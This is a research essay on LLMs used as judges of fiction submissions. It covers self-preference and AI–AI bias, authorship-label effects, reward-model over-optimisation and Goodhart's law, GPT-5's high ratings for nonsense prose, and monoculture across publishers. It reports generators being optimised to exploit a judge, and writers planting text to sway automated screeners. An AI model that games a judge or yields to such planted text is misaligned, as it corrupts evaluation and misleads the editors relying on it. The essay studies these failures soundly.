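*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own output above other texts that people consider equally good. Human judgement is essential to this definition because, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a model compared with a much weaker one may be right to prefer its own output every time.

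The cleanest test of whether a model favours its own work is to have it judge pairs of stories that readers consider equally good, one written by the model and one by someone else. Given 200 such pairs, an unbiased model would pick its own story about 100 times. If it picks its own 130 times, it favours itself by 15 percentage points.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead use pairs in which people preferred one of the texts. Their formula compares how often the judge agrees with people in two situations:

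Bias = P(judge picks its own text | people prefer that text) − P(judge picks the other text | people prefer the other text)

Zero means no bias, and 1 means the judge always picks its own text. Suppose readers prefer the judge's story in 100 pairs and the other story in another 100. If the judge agrees with them on 80 of the first hundred and 60 of the second, its bias is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

Wataoka and colleagues applied the formula to eight models, using conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 had the highest bias, and three weaker models slightly undervalued their own answers. These are GPT-4's counts:

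| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% when they didn't, which gives a bias of 0.52. Although the bias score is high, people also preferred GPT-4's answer in seven of every eight pairs. GPT-4 picked its own answer 2,012 times in total, only 52 more than people did.

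Most of GPT-4's bias score of 0.52 could arise without any favouritism, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in far more of the pairs. A hypothetical judge could disagree with people 268 times, as GPT-4 did, but 134 times in each direction. It would pick GPT-4's answer exactly as often as people did, yet the formula would give it a bias of 1,826/1,960 − 144/278, or 0.41. A buyer who uses this formula would do better with a test set in which people prefer each side about equally often.

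### Films, products and papers

Comparing the judge's overall choices with people's choices avoids this problem. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) made this comparison by pairing a human-written description with an AI-written one for each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. For the films, the human text was a plot summary from Wikipedia, and a model wrote the other summary given only the title and year. The researchers asked five models which film they would recommend buying, without saying who had written the summaries.

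The table shows how often people and models chose the AI-written description.

| Description of | People, GPT-4 text | Models, GPT-4 text | People, GPT-3.5 text | Models, GPT-3.5 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap was very large for products but much smaller for films, and it disappeared when GPT-3.5 wrote the plot summaries. Only 13 research assistants supplied the human choices, about six for each kind of description, so the human percentages are rough. The assistants could also say they had no preference, whereas the models were told to choose.

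The models' tendency to pick whichever text came first may have hidden some of their preference for AI text. GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time. The researchers ran every pair in both orders so that this tendency favoured neither side, but it still pulled the result towards 50%. In their example, a model picks the first text 80% of the time regardless of who wrote it, and chooses AI text in 90% of the remaining cases. Its measured preference for AI text would be only 58%.

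In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025), Yu objected that the models might be responding to surface style, or to writing that really was more polished. In *Reply to Yu et al* (2025), Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues answered that they count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's, so a preference for polish that people share doesn't count. They accepted that style might be the cause, but still thought it a mistake to treat the style of a description as evidence about the thing described.

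That argument is strong for products and weaker for fiction, where style is part of what an editor is buying. The film experiment is most relevant to an agent who has a model screen synopses. For complete stories, the closest evidence is the test by Tutone and colleagues, in which a Llama model scored AI stories higher on all 11 qualities although readers saw little difference. None of those stories came from Llama, so a preference for its own work doesn't explain the higher scores.

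### The effect of a label

When a model is told which text is AI-written, it can prefer the human-written one. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They selected 30 retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and models then chose which passage better matched the style, such as "Cockney" or "Science Fiction".

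Some judges saw no information about authorship, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels that presented Queneau's text as AI-generated. In a second experiment, 14 models compared Queneau's passages with passages that the same 14 models had written. The table shows how often each group chose the passage actually written by AI.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
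| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models, GPT-4 passages | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, passages by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the 13 models' choices by 34.3. Every model's choices moved more than people's did. The original labels credited Queneau by name, which might have influenced the judges, but the effect persisted when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and even when they were "an award-winning AI" and "a human".

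One of the 30 exercises bans the letter "e", a rule that anyone can check, and GPT-4's version broke it nine times. Models chose this version 29% of the time when it was labelled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labelled as human-written. But people chose it 39% of the time under the correct label and 18% under the false one, though only about 30 people saw each version of the labels.

The models' explanations also changed with the labels. One model, given the correct labels, praised the "extensive phonetic representation" in Queneau's Cockney passage, while another, given swapped labels, called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible". An editor could easily mistake such an explanation for evidence about the prose. In the second experiment, swapping the labels changed the verdict in 32.5% of 5,846 comparisons. The percentages in the table imply that about nine in ten of those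 changes favoured the passage labelled human.

These results are compatible with a hidden preference for machine style, because the label and the prose influence the judge separately. The judge responds to the prose either way, and a label adds whatever the model has learned to associate with AI writing. Haverals and Martin suggest that training data often mentions AI writing alongside criticism, and that training on human approval teaches models to defer to people. The models picked GPT-4's film summaries 70% of the time when they were unlabelled. If a correct label lowered that by 15 points, as it did in the 14-model experiment, they would still pick the summaries 55% of the time.

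However, without labels, the 13 models in the Queneau experiment chose GPT-4's passages less often than people did. A general preference for machine prose may have mattered less because the task was to match a named style. The models' training data may also have included Queneau's book.

A magazine that uses a model to screen submissions would reward dishonesty if it showed the model writers' disclosures. A writer who admitted using AI would be marked down, while one who concealed it would keep any advantage that the style brings. The magazine can prevent this by withholding disclosures, names and cover letters from the model and enforcing its rules on AI separately.

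### Why a judge might favour machine prose

Early researchers suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on summaries of news articles. When two of these models compared their summaries with each other's, their average preferences for their own work added up to more than 100%. The two models couldn't both be right, so at least one was favouring itself. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those by people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy.

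The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a version recognised its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove recognition causes the preference. They also tested labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, but the labels made no clear difference on the other set.

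Later work casts doubt on how well models recognise their own writing. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten systems had produced a text, and their accuracy was close to the 10% expected by chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models asked to identify their own answer instead picked the one they rated best. Some of the disagreement comes from the test format, since Panickssery and colleagues also found recognition much harder when a model saw one text at a time. A gate that scores manuscripts individually would use that harder format. Self-recognition also can't explain why Llama gave such high marks to other companies' models.

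Predictability is a more likely explanation for why models favour their own writing. Wataoka and colleagues used perplexity to measure how predictable chatbot answers were to each judge. Most of the judges favoured more predictable answers, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. For most of them, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer. On this account, a model favours its own text because that text is unusually predictable to it, and it will favour equally predictable text by anyone else. But the researchers couldn't obtain perplexity for GPT-4, so they never tested the explanation on the model with the largest bias. They did test later Llama models, which also responded to predictability more than people did.

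Other experiments suggest that predictability is only part of the cause:

- *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' treatment of their own and others' output among the most predictable texts only. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the result was 1.03 for health answers but 1.48 for computer code. It rose to 1.88 for code that the judge recognised as its own, so recognition may still matter in some fields.
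- *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a judge that favoured English answers over Chinese ones. Differences in perplexity correlated with its preferences at only −0.3 to −0.4, which means they accounted for 9 to 16% of the variation.

Shared training could explain why models also prefer writing by other companies' models. Developers train on much of the same text and reward similar kinds of answer, so prose that is predictable to one model tends to be predictable to another, and judges may favour it for that reason.

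Real differences in quality must also account for some of the preference. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), readers found the AI story more enjoyable than the human one in 67% of comparisons. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which ordinary readers often preferred AI writing while experts consistently favoured human writing. The size of a judge's bias therefore depends on whose taste is the standard. A judge that picked AI text 67% of the time would have no bias relative to the readers in the kitsch study. It would have a bias of 40 percentage points relative to the trained writers in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, who thought the prompted models' excerpts better written only 27% of the time.

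Some apparent self-preference is poor judging. A model is likely to answer a hard question badly and also to judge the answers badly, so it will sometimes prefer its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an estimate by Roytburg and colleagues that this kind of uncertainty explains roughly 90% of measured self-preference. The estimate comes from research that can check answers against a key, so it can't be assumed to apply to fiction, which has no key. It is still a reason to distrust any measurement of self-preference that lacks a human comparison.

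The evidence on fiction is more consistent with AI judges overvaluing familiar prose than with their recognising and favouring their own work. Which explanation is correct affects which remedies can work.

### Remedies

The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the submissions, but this would only remove the judge's preference for its own output. Laurito and colleagues' judges also favoured text from other companies' models. The precaution is also hard to apply, because submissions will come from several models and an editor rarely knows which.

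Disguising authorship has had mixed results. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) reduced a judge's self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms before showing it two answers. When they removed the stylistic differences more thoroughly, the preference came back. They concluded that a judge can recognise and favour its own text by its meaning as well as its wording. An editor couldn't use the thorough version on fiction, because it would erase much of what she wants to assess, but she could use the synonyms as a check. If a story's score jumps after a few harmless substitutions, the score is too unreliable to justify a rejection.

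A more technical method adjusts the judge's internal activity as it runs. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that this reversed up to 97% of the cases in which a judge wrongly preferred its own news summary, and that it worked better than changing the instructions. A preference counted as wrong if it went against the verdict of a panel of models from different families, so if every model on the panel overvalues machine prose, the adjusted judge will too. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a magazine using a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

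Panels of models have the same weakness when they do the judging themselves. Averaging their verdicts cancels preferences that differ between models but keeps any that they share. Wataoka and colleagues propose giving a model's verdict less weight when the text is very predictable to that model. This targets the suspected cause more directly, but they didn't test it.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that larger judges, and those that reason before giving a verdict, showed less harmful self-preference on tasks with checkable answers. It predicts that the pattern will carry over to subjective work. This is plausible where the bias comes from failing to notice errors, but less so where it comes from a preference for familiar prose, because more reasoning may only produce a better defence of that preference.

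Human ratings are the right standard for calibrating a judge. An editor could collect 200 pairs of human and AI stories that she considers equally good and count how often the judge picks the AI one. The margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way, small enough to detect a gap as large as the one for GPT-4's film summaries. But she would have to read at least 400 stories, as many as the Bombay magazine accepts for an issue.

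Correcting the bias is harder than measuring it. Deducting points from AI stories requires a way to detect them, and the detector's mistakes would end up in the quality scores. Deducting points for predictability avoids that problem because it applies to every text. But it would also penalize good stories written in plain, predictable prose, which readers themselves slightly prefer. The editor would have to estimate how much stronger the judge's preference is than her own, then check the corrected scores on stories she hadn't used for the estimate.

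### Who would lose their place

The film result gives a rough idea of how much a biased judge could affect selection. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, the gap between people's 58% and the models' 70% is equivalent to adding nearly half a standard deviation to every AI text's score. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 stories, 200 of them AI-written, with the same range of quality in both groups, and the judge passes the top 100. An unbiased judge would pass about 80 human stories and 20 AI stories, while a judge with this bias would pass about 65 and 35. The bias would lower a human writer's chance of passing from 10% to about 8%, or to about 6% if half the stories were AI-written.

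These figures rely on a preference measured on film summaries, and that preference might be smaller or absent in a real slush pile. *AI Self-Preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* describes the implications of self-preference for real-world decisions as understudied.

If models do favour machine-written work when screening real submissions, the preference will mainly hurt human writers with an unusual style, because a judge that rewards predictable prose also rewards humans who write predictably. Laurito and colleagues add that models may be reacting partly to signs of a writer's social background, which AI prose tends to lack. Their experiments can't separate that from a reaction to human prose in general, but a magazine that publishes dialect or translated fiction has reason to test for it.

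A writer could offset some of this bias by having a good model revise her story. Laurito and colleagues call the price of that help a "gate tax", because writers would be paying to get past a defect in the judge. Writers who can't afford the best models would be at a disadvantage, and those with an unusual style might have to give some of it up.

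## What happens when work is written to please the automated judge

If many writers have a model revise their stories to get past a biased judge, the judge's past accuracy is no longer a guide to how well it will work next year. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose a magazine receives 100 stories, 20 of them good, and its judge passes any story with vivid sensory detail. Sixteen of the good stories and 16 of the weak ones have such detail, so half of the stories the judge passes are good. Writers then learn what the judge looks for, and half of those whose weak stories lacked sensory detail add some. The judge now passes 64 stories, of which 16 are good. It detects sensory detail as well as before, but the share of good stories among those it passes has fallen from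 a half to a quarter.

### Choosing the best of many drafts

OpenAI researchers Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a huge number of verdicts on true quality, and paying people for them would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in place of people. They then trained smaller reward models, which served as the imperfect judges, on the large model's choices between pairs of answers.

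A generator then wrote n answers to the same instruction, the small judge picked its favourite, and the researchers looked up the large model's score for that answer. As n grew, the small judge's scores kept climbing. The large model's scores rose at first, then levelled off and fell. This is over-optimisation, and for this method of selection the results fitted a simple formula:

true quality = d(a − bd)

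Quality here means the improvement over a single random draft. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the selected answers differ from what the generator normally writes. For the best of n drafts, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how fast quality rises at the start, and b sets how fast the judge's errors reduce the gain.

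Multiplying out gives ad − bd², whose slope is a − 2bd. The slope reaches zero at d = a/2b, where quality peaks at a²/4b. Quality returns to its starting point when bd equals a, at d = a/b, and further selection produces work worse than a random draft. The table uses invented values, a = 1 and b = 0.4, with quality in standard deviations.

| Drafts the judge chooses from | Distance d | True quality |
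|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | −0.42 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger judges and judges with more training data could select from more drafts before quality fell, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A stronger generator didn't reach the peak any sooner. When the researchers trained the generator on the judge's scores instead of picking among its drafts, the results fit a slightly different formula, d(a − b ln d), with the same rise and fall.

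An automated judge that passes the top quarter of submissions selects only mildly. The divergence between the passed submissions and the full set is ln 4, about the same as from choosing the best of ten drafts. But writers can also select before they submit. Suppose each of 1,000 entrants has the same generator write 100 drafts and submits the one that the magazine's own judge scores highest. If the magazine prints the top-scoring submission, it is printing the highest-scoring of 100,000 drafts.

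The invented numbers in the table are not a forecast for fiction. The experiment used general instructions given to chatbots, and it treated another model's judgments as the truth. That model may make some of the same mistakes as the judges it trained. The closest result for stories comes from the LitBench test, where crowd workers showed a modest preference for the story the reward model scored highest out of 64 over the one it scored lowest. But the test compared only those two stories, so it can't show whether the highest-scoring story out of 10 would have been better than the highest-scoring story out of 64.

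### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the judge's marks can't explain the fall. If a mark is true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in quality is the work's lead in marks multiplied by quality's share of the variance. When noise makes up half the variance, for example, half of the lead is expected to be real. Choosing from more drafts therefore always raises the expected quality of the winner. Even a judge whose marks correlate with readers' at only 0.35 would, on average, pick a story nearly half a standard deviation better from 10,000 drafts than from 100.

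Gao and colleagues think that quality falls mainly because selection pushes the work outside the range of the judge's training data. In their example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the judge will learn to reward length. Heavy selection will then produce answers far longer than any the judge was trained on, where extra length no longer helps.

A judge can also reward something that accompanies quality without causing it. Careful writers may submit manuscripts with few typos, but correcting the typos in a dull story doesn't make it more interesting.

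The researchers listed deliberate manipulation as another possible cause, but thought their generators, all from the GPT-3 family, were too weak for it. They warned that the formula may break down with more capable models. Some of the work in a slush pile is by human writers, who have always been able to work out what a gatekeeper wants.

### How much pressure a judge can take

Some developers train a generator directly on human choices, without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this method also leads to over-optimisation, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent it and may have made it worse, so removing one known weakness from a judge doesn't guarantee protection against the others.

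Training a judge on more human choices makes it more robust, but with sharply diminishing returns. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained judges on up to 300,000 preferences generated by a much larger reward model with 70 billion parameters. The quality that selection could achieve grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a relationship that explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their results.

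Their mathematical argument explains why the growth is slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M texts and give no information about any others. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M texts is on average at most about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean. That limit is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much data raises it by less than 40%. The safe amount of selection, measured by divergence, grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

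Retraining the judge repeatedly is a more promising defence. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that if developers train the generator in k stages, with a fresh judge at each stage, final quality improves by bd ln k. At a magazine, editors would keep marking current submissions, including those the judge scores highly, and retrain the judge on their verdicts. Aouad and colleagues also cite studies in which combining several reward models, or marking uncertain cases cautiously, reduced over-optimisation. But according to a proof they cite, a judge that nobody could game would have to rank every way of writing in the same order as the true standard, or make no distinctions at all.

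### High marks for nonsense

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Christoph Heilig, an academic at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, found its literary prose full of images that made no sense. He suggested that OpenAI had optimised the model to write what other language models rate highly, whether or not people find it coherent. If he is right, GPT-5's fiction is an example of over-optimisation against an automated judge.

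The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes how he tested the models as judges. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a street in the rain and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10. He repeated the tests many times. One of the most extreme versions, which included the words "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum", got a high mark.

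Heilig published a first experiment in August 2025 and has since run similar tests on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest as of March 2026. The models consistently rated nonsense higher than the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. Adding nonsense to an argument could also change their verdict on it. Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to call some of his original phrases a "literary experiment". He suspects that OpenAI taught it to recognise them, though they may have reached the training data through publicity. Whatever the reason, newer versions still gave nonsense high marks.

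These results are a serious warning about the models as judges, but they don't establish where their preference came from. Outsiders can't inspect GPT-5's training, and a model could also have learned from ordinary books and reviews that rare words and dense imagery tend to accompany literary praise, without being optimised against a judge. Comparing a generator before and after training on a judge's scores would help to decide between these explanations. If Heilig is right, the judge's marks should rise while readers' marks fall. He reports that the effect can pass from one model to the next when models judge each other's work, as his explanation would predict.

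The work had not been peer reviewed by March 2026, and he ran the later repeat tests himself. He also chose the word "nonsense" to describe the sentences. A panel of poetry editors who rated them without knowing their purpose would provide a firmer standard, and might like a few of them.

Heilig's results seem to conflict with the finding that judges favour predictable prose, since his extreme sentences combine words that rarely appear together. Both can be true if a judge's habits on ordinary stories don't carry over to extreme ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in quality to this failure, which means that a publisher can't learn how a judge will treat strange text by testing the judge on normal submissions.

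Ornament may sway models less when they judge whole stories. For *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) damaged pieces of writing in different ways and had models mark the results. Simplifying a piece's vocabulary lowered its mark by 0.41 points on average, while damaging its voice lowered the mark by 2.3 and damaging its structure by 2.8. This suggests that fancy words contribute little to a model's mark for a complete piece. But Moëll removed qualities from finished writing, whereas Heilig added ornament to three sentences with almost no structure to judge. Adding Heilig's ornament to complete stories would show which result matters more for submissions.

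### When a model marks the improvement

Some researchers use models to improve a writing system and then use another model to measure the improvement. A higher score means either that the stories have become better or that they have moved closer to what models rate highly, and the score alone can't distinguish the two. This circularity is a problem even when nobody is trying to game the score.

For *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of a small Llama model different personas, such as a "Humanistic Writer", and had each write a science-fiction story of about 300 words. The copies criticised one another's drafts, then each revised its own story without seeing the others' revisions, which was meant to keep the stories from becoming alike. After three rounds, GPT-4o scored the stories from 0 to 5 on scientific concepts, logic, characters, world-building and ethical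 themes. Stories from the review process averaged 4.00 across the five criteria, compared with 3.54 for stories written in one go by a single copy.

The critics and the judge were different models, so the judge was not scoring revisions based on its own feedback. But the critics' feedback covered world-building, speculative consistency and character depth, which are nearly the same as three of the judge's criteria. Revising a story to satisfy the critics would therefore tend to raise its score even if readers preferred the first draft.

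Nine students also marked the stories from the review process, and their averages correlated respectably with GPT-4o's marks, at 0.61 to 0.69 on the five criteria. They never saw the stories written in one go, so their marks support GPT-4o's ranking within one group but can't test the paper's main claim, which is about the difference between the groups. If the students had given those stories 4.00 as well, the improvement would exist only in GPT-4o's marks.

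Another possibility is that the process mostly prevents complete failures, which is useful, but hardly improves a competent story. The single-copy stories averaged 3.54 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, compared with about 0.3 for the reviewed stories. The single-copy figures are roughly what would result if 9% of those stories scored zero and the rest averaged 3.9. Reading the lowest-scoring stories would be a quick way to check.

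Li and colleagues had GPT-4o mark the stories, and they also measured how far the stories' words and meanings departed from a collection of 1,003 classic science-fiction novels. The review process scored highest both in GPT-4o's marks and on these measures. The measures don't depend on a model's opinion, but the researchers acknowledge that a high figure may reflect randomness instead of better writing. Heilig's sentence about the eschaton would probably do well on them. When GPT-4o wrote the stories as well as marking them, its stories got the highest marks but scored lower for novelty than those of the small Llama model. The researchers suggest self-preference as a reason.

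*Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation* (2025) gives independent reason for caution about GPT-4o as a judge. It found that GPT-4o agreed less with human raters than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did and tended to score AI texts above human ones, so the researchers used Claude. That result may not apply to English science fiction, but a team choosing a judge for either kind of writing could run the same comparison first. A judge's scores can also be too high to show any improvement, as happened when Tutone and colleagues tested a Llama judge on the creativity of AI stories.

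In the *LLM Review* experiment, most of GPT-4o's marks peaked after three rounds of criticism and then declined. This pattern resembles Gao's curve, but it isn't evidence of over-optimisation, in which the judge's marks keep rising while real quality falls. Detecting over-optimisation requires a second measure of quality besides the judge's marks.

Human readers could supply it at modest cost. For each of the 100 prompts, a reader would get one story from each method, unlabelled and in random order, and pick the better one. The margin of error would be about ten percentage points, so a 65% preference for the reviewed stories would be convincing. GPT-4o would also pick the better story from each pair. If it picked the reviewed story 80% of the time and readers picked it 55% of the time, most of the apparent gain would be specific to GPT-4o's preferences. Repeating the test after each round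 would show whether the gains level off for readers before they do for GPT-4o.

### Editors can be gamed too

Writers have always studied editors, and human taste has its own weaknesses. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who wasn't involved in Heilig's work, told AFP, according to The Star's report, that he isn't sure people are very different from the models in this respect.

The Commonwealth prize supports him. In the New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026), a critic complains that something hums, moans or sits hushed in nearly every sentence of "The Serpent in the Grove", and that its similes rarely match anything a person could perceive. The critic also thinks many of the sentences are too opaque to have been written by AI, because AI usually writes with careful grammar. If the critic is right about the prose, people who judge fiction can reward empty ornament much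 as Heilig's models did.

But the difference in speed is large. A writer can get only three verdicts a year from the Bombay magazine, so collecting 1,000 would take over 300 years. A writer with access to the model the magazine uses can get 1,000 scores in an evening and keep the changes that raise her score. She doesn't need the magazine's exact instructions if a plausible rubric gives similar scores. Some writers will also add text meant to sway an automated judge regardless of the story's merits.

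Exploiting a model's preferences also has a wider effect than exploiting an editor's. A writer who learns that one editor loves stories about lighthouses gains an advantage with that editor, but the editor's colleagues may be tired of such stories. A technique that works on a model works in every submission the model reads, for as long as the magazine uses that model. A developer can correct a model's known weakness everywhere at once, which is impossible with human editors, but correcting its response to one set of phrases may leave the underlying preference unchanged.

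The ability of people and models to notice an overused device is harder to compare. An editor with 60 stories to read will probably tire of the quiet humming by the tenth, as Hume expected readers to tire of florid writing. A model that scores each story separately can't detect the repetition, though it might if the editor showed it the stories together. But people don't always notice in time. The Commonwealth judges passed the humming, and readers on the internet objected after publication.

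Those readers could object because the story was in print. An editor whose judge is being gamed can't see the good stories it rejects, but she can count how many she likes among those it passes. If that number falls from nine to four within a year while the judge passes as many stories as before, either the submissions have got worse or writers have adapted to the judge. She may be able to tell which by reading the highest-scoring stories one after another, because writers who have adapted to the same judge will tend to use the same devices.

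## What happens when many publishers use the same judge

A writer whose story is rejected by one magazine can send it to another, so no single magazine decides whether it is published. Suppose a story has a 10% chance at each of 20 magazines that judge independently. The chance that all 20 reject it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so it has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. If all 20 use the same judge, and that judge gives the story the same verdict every time, the chance is only 10%.

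Each magazine still accepts one story in ten, so an editor who checks only her own magazine's acceptance rate won't notice the change. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) argues for studying all the systems in a market together, because people whom every system fails have no alternative.

Real editors partly agree, so they fall between the two extremes. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that each magazine accepts the 10% of stories it scores highest.

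| Correlation between magazines' scores | Chance that a random story gets at least one acceptance from 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 52% |
| 0.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 10% |

In the study by Kaufman, Baer and Cole, published writers' ratings of short stories imply a correlation of about 0.55 between two judges, so about half is a fairer estimate for human editors than 88%. Judges also don't have to differ much to help. In the table, a story's chance at a correlation of 0.8 is still three times what it would be with one shared judge.

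### A fixed number of pages

These figures don't account for the limit on how many stories magazines can print. If the story the shared judge ranks highest gets 20 offers, its author accepts one and the other 19 magazines move down the ranking. Twenty magazines with nine places each will print 180 stories whichever judges they use.

Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, modelled this situation with firms hiring from a pool of applicants. They found that a shared judge changes which applicants are left without a job, but not how many. They assumed that each applicant has one true value, which each firm estimates with some random error. When firms judge independently, an applicant needs only one high estimate to get a job. If there are many firms and very large errors are rare, the firms hire almost exactly the best applicants, even if every firm's judgment is poor.

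For example, suppose one story is better than another by one standard deviation of the judges' error. A single judge will rank the two in the wrong order about 24% of the time. If 20 independent judges score both stories and only each story's highest score counts, the order will be wrong less than 10% of the time.

A shared judge has advantages for applicants, though. Those it favours get several offers and can choose among them. Applying widely also matters less, which helps people who can't do so. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a job market using real résumés. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only twice as likely when every firm used the same model.

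In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that the popular complaint about people being rejected everywhere fails when the number of jobs is fixed. They take two other objections more seriously. A market with one judge loses the information that varied judges would provide, and it tends to pick familiar candidates over unfamiliar ones who might be excellent. The second objection matters a great deal for fiction, because readers can't come to like an unfamiliar kind of story if no magazine prints it.

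Both papers mostly assume that firms want the same thing, but literary magazines have different preferences. Peng and Garg suggest that a shared judge might do more harm where preferences differ, because it would give less weight to an applicant's fit with a particular firm.

### How a better tool can leave everyone worse off

A shared tool can lower the quality of what a market selects even if it is more accurate than any editor. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for two firms that each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate according to either its own private ranking or the tool's ranking, which is the same for both firms.

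The same thing can happen with two magazines and three stories worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that each pair of stories in the wrong order multiplies the probability of a ranking by 0.5 for an editor and by 0.46 for the tool. The tool then puts the best story first 60% of the time, and an editor does so 57% of the time. The table shows the average value of the story a magazine ends up with.

| | Other magazine uses its editor | Other magazine uses the tool |
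|---|---|---|
| Magazine uses its editor | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| Magazine uses the tool | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each magazine does better with the tool, whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would have got by keeping their editors. When both use the tool, the magazine that chooses second relies on the same mistaken judgments as the first, whereas an editor would judge the remaining stories independently.

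Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions:

- When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate at the top of either one is still better, on average, than the candidate it puts second.
- The firm that chooses second does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

If both conditions hold, then however accurate the editors are, there is some more accurate tool that leaves everyone worse off. But a tool much more accurate than the editors makes everyone better off. The conditions also don't always hold. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference, and under another, with 15 candidates, sharing can be an advantage.

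The losses also tend to be small. In the example above, the loss is about half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan report one case with a loss of about 4% and another, with three firms, where average quality falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in a related hiring model. A publisher therefore has more reason to worry about losing variety, which these models don't count, than about a large fall in average quality.

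### Different models, similar mistakes

Magazines could each use a different model, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so if magazines all upgrade to the best judges, their verdicts may become more alike.

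Using different models still helped in the simulated job market, where twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all the firms used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none, and some of those were presumably unsuited to the job. If each firm had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have got none.

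Random guessing is a weak baseline, because people answering independently would still make the same mistake on a question with one tempting wrong answer. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the amount of "excess" agreement depends on what researchers assume independence looks like, and on which models and questions they include.

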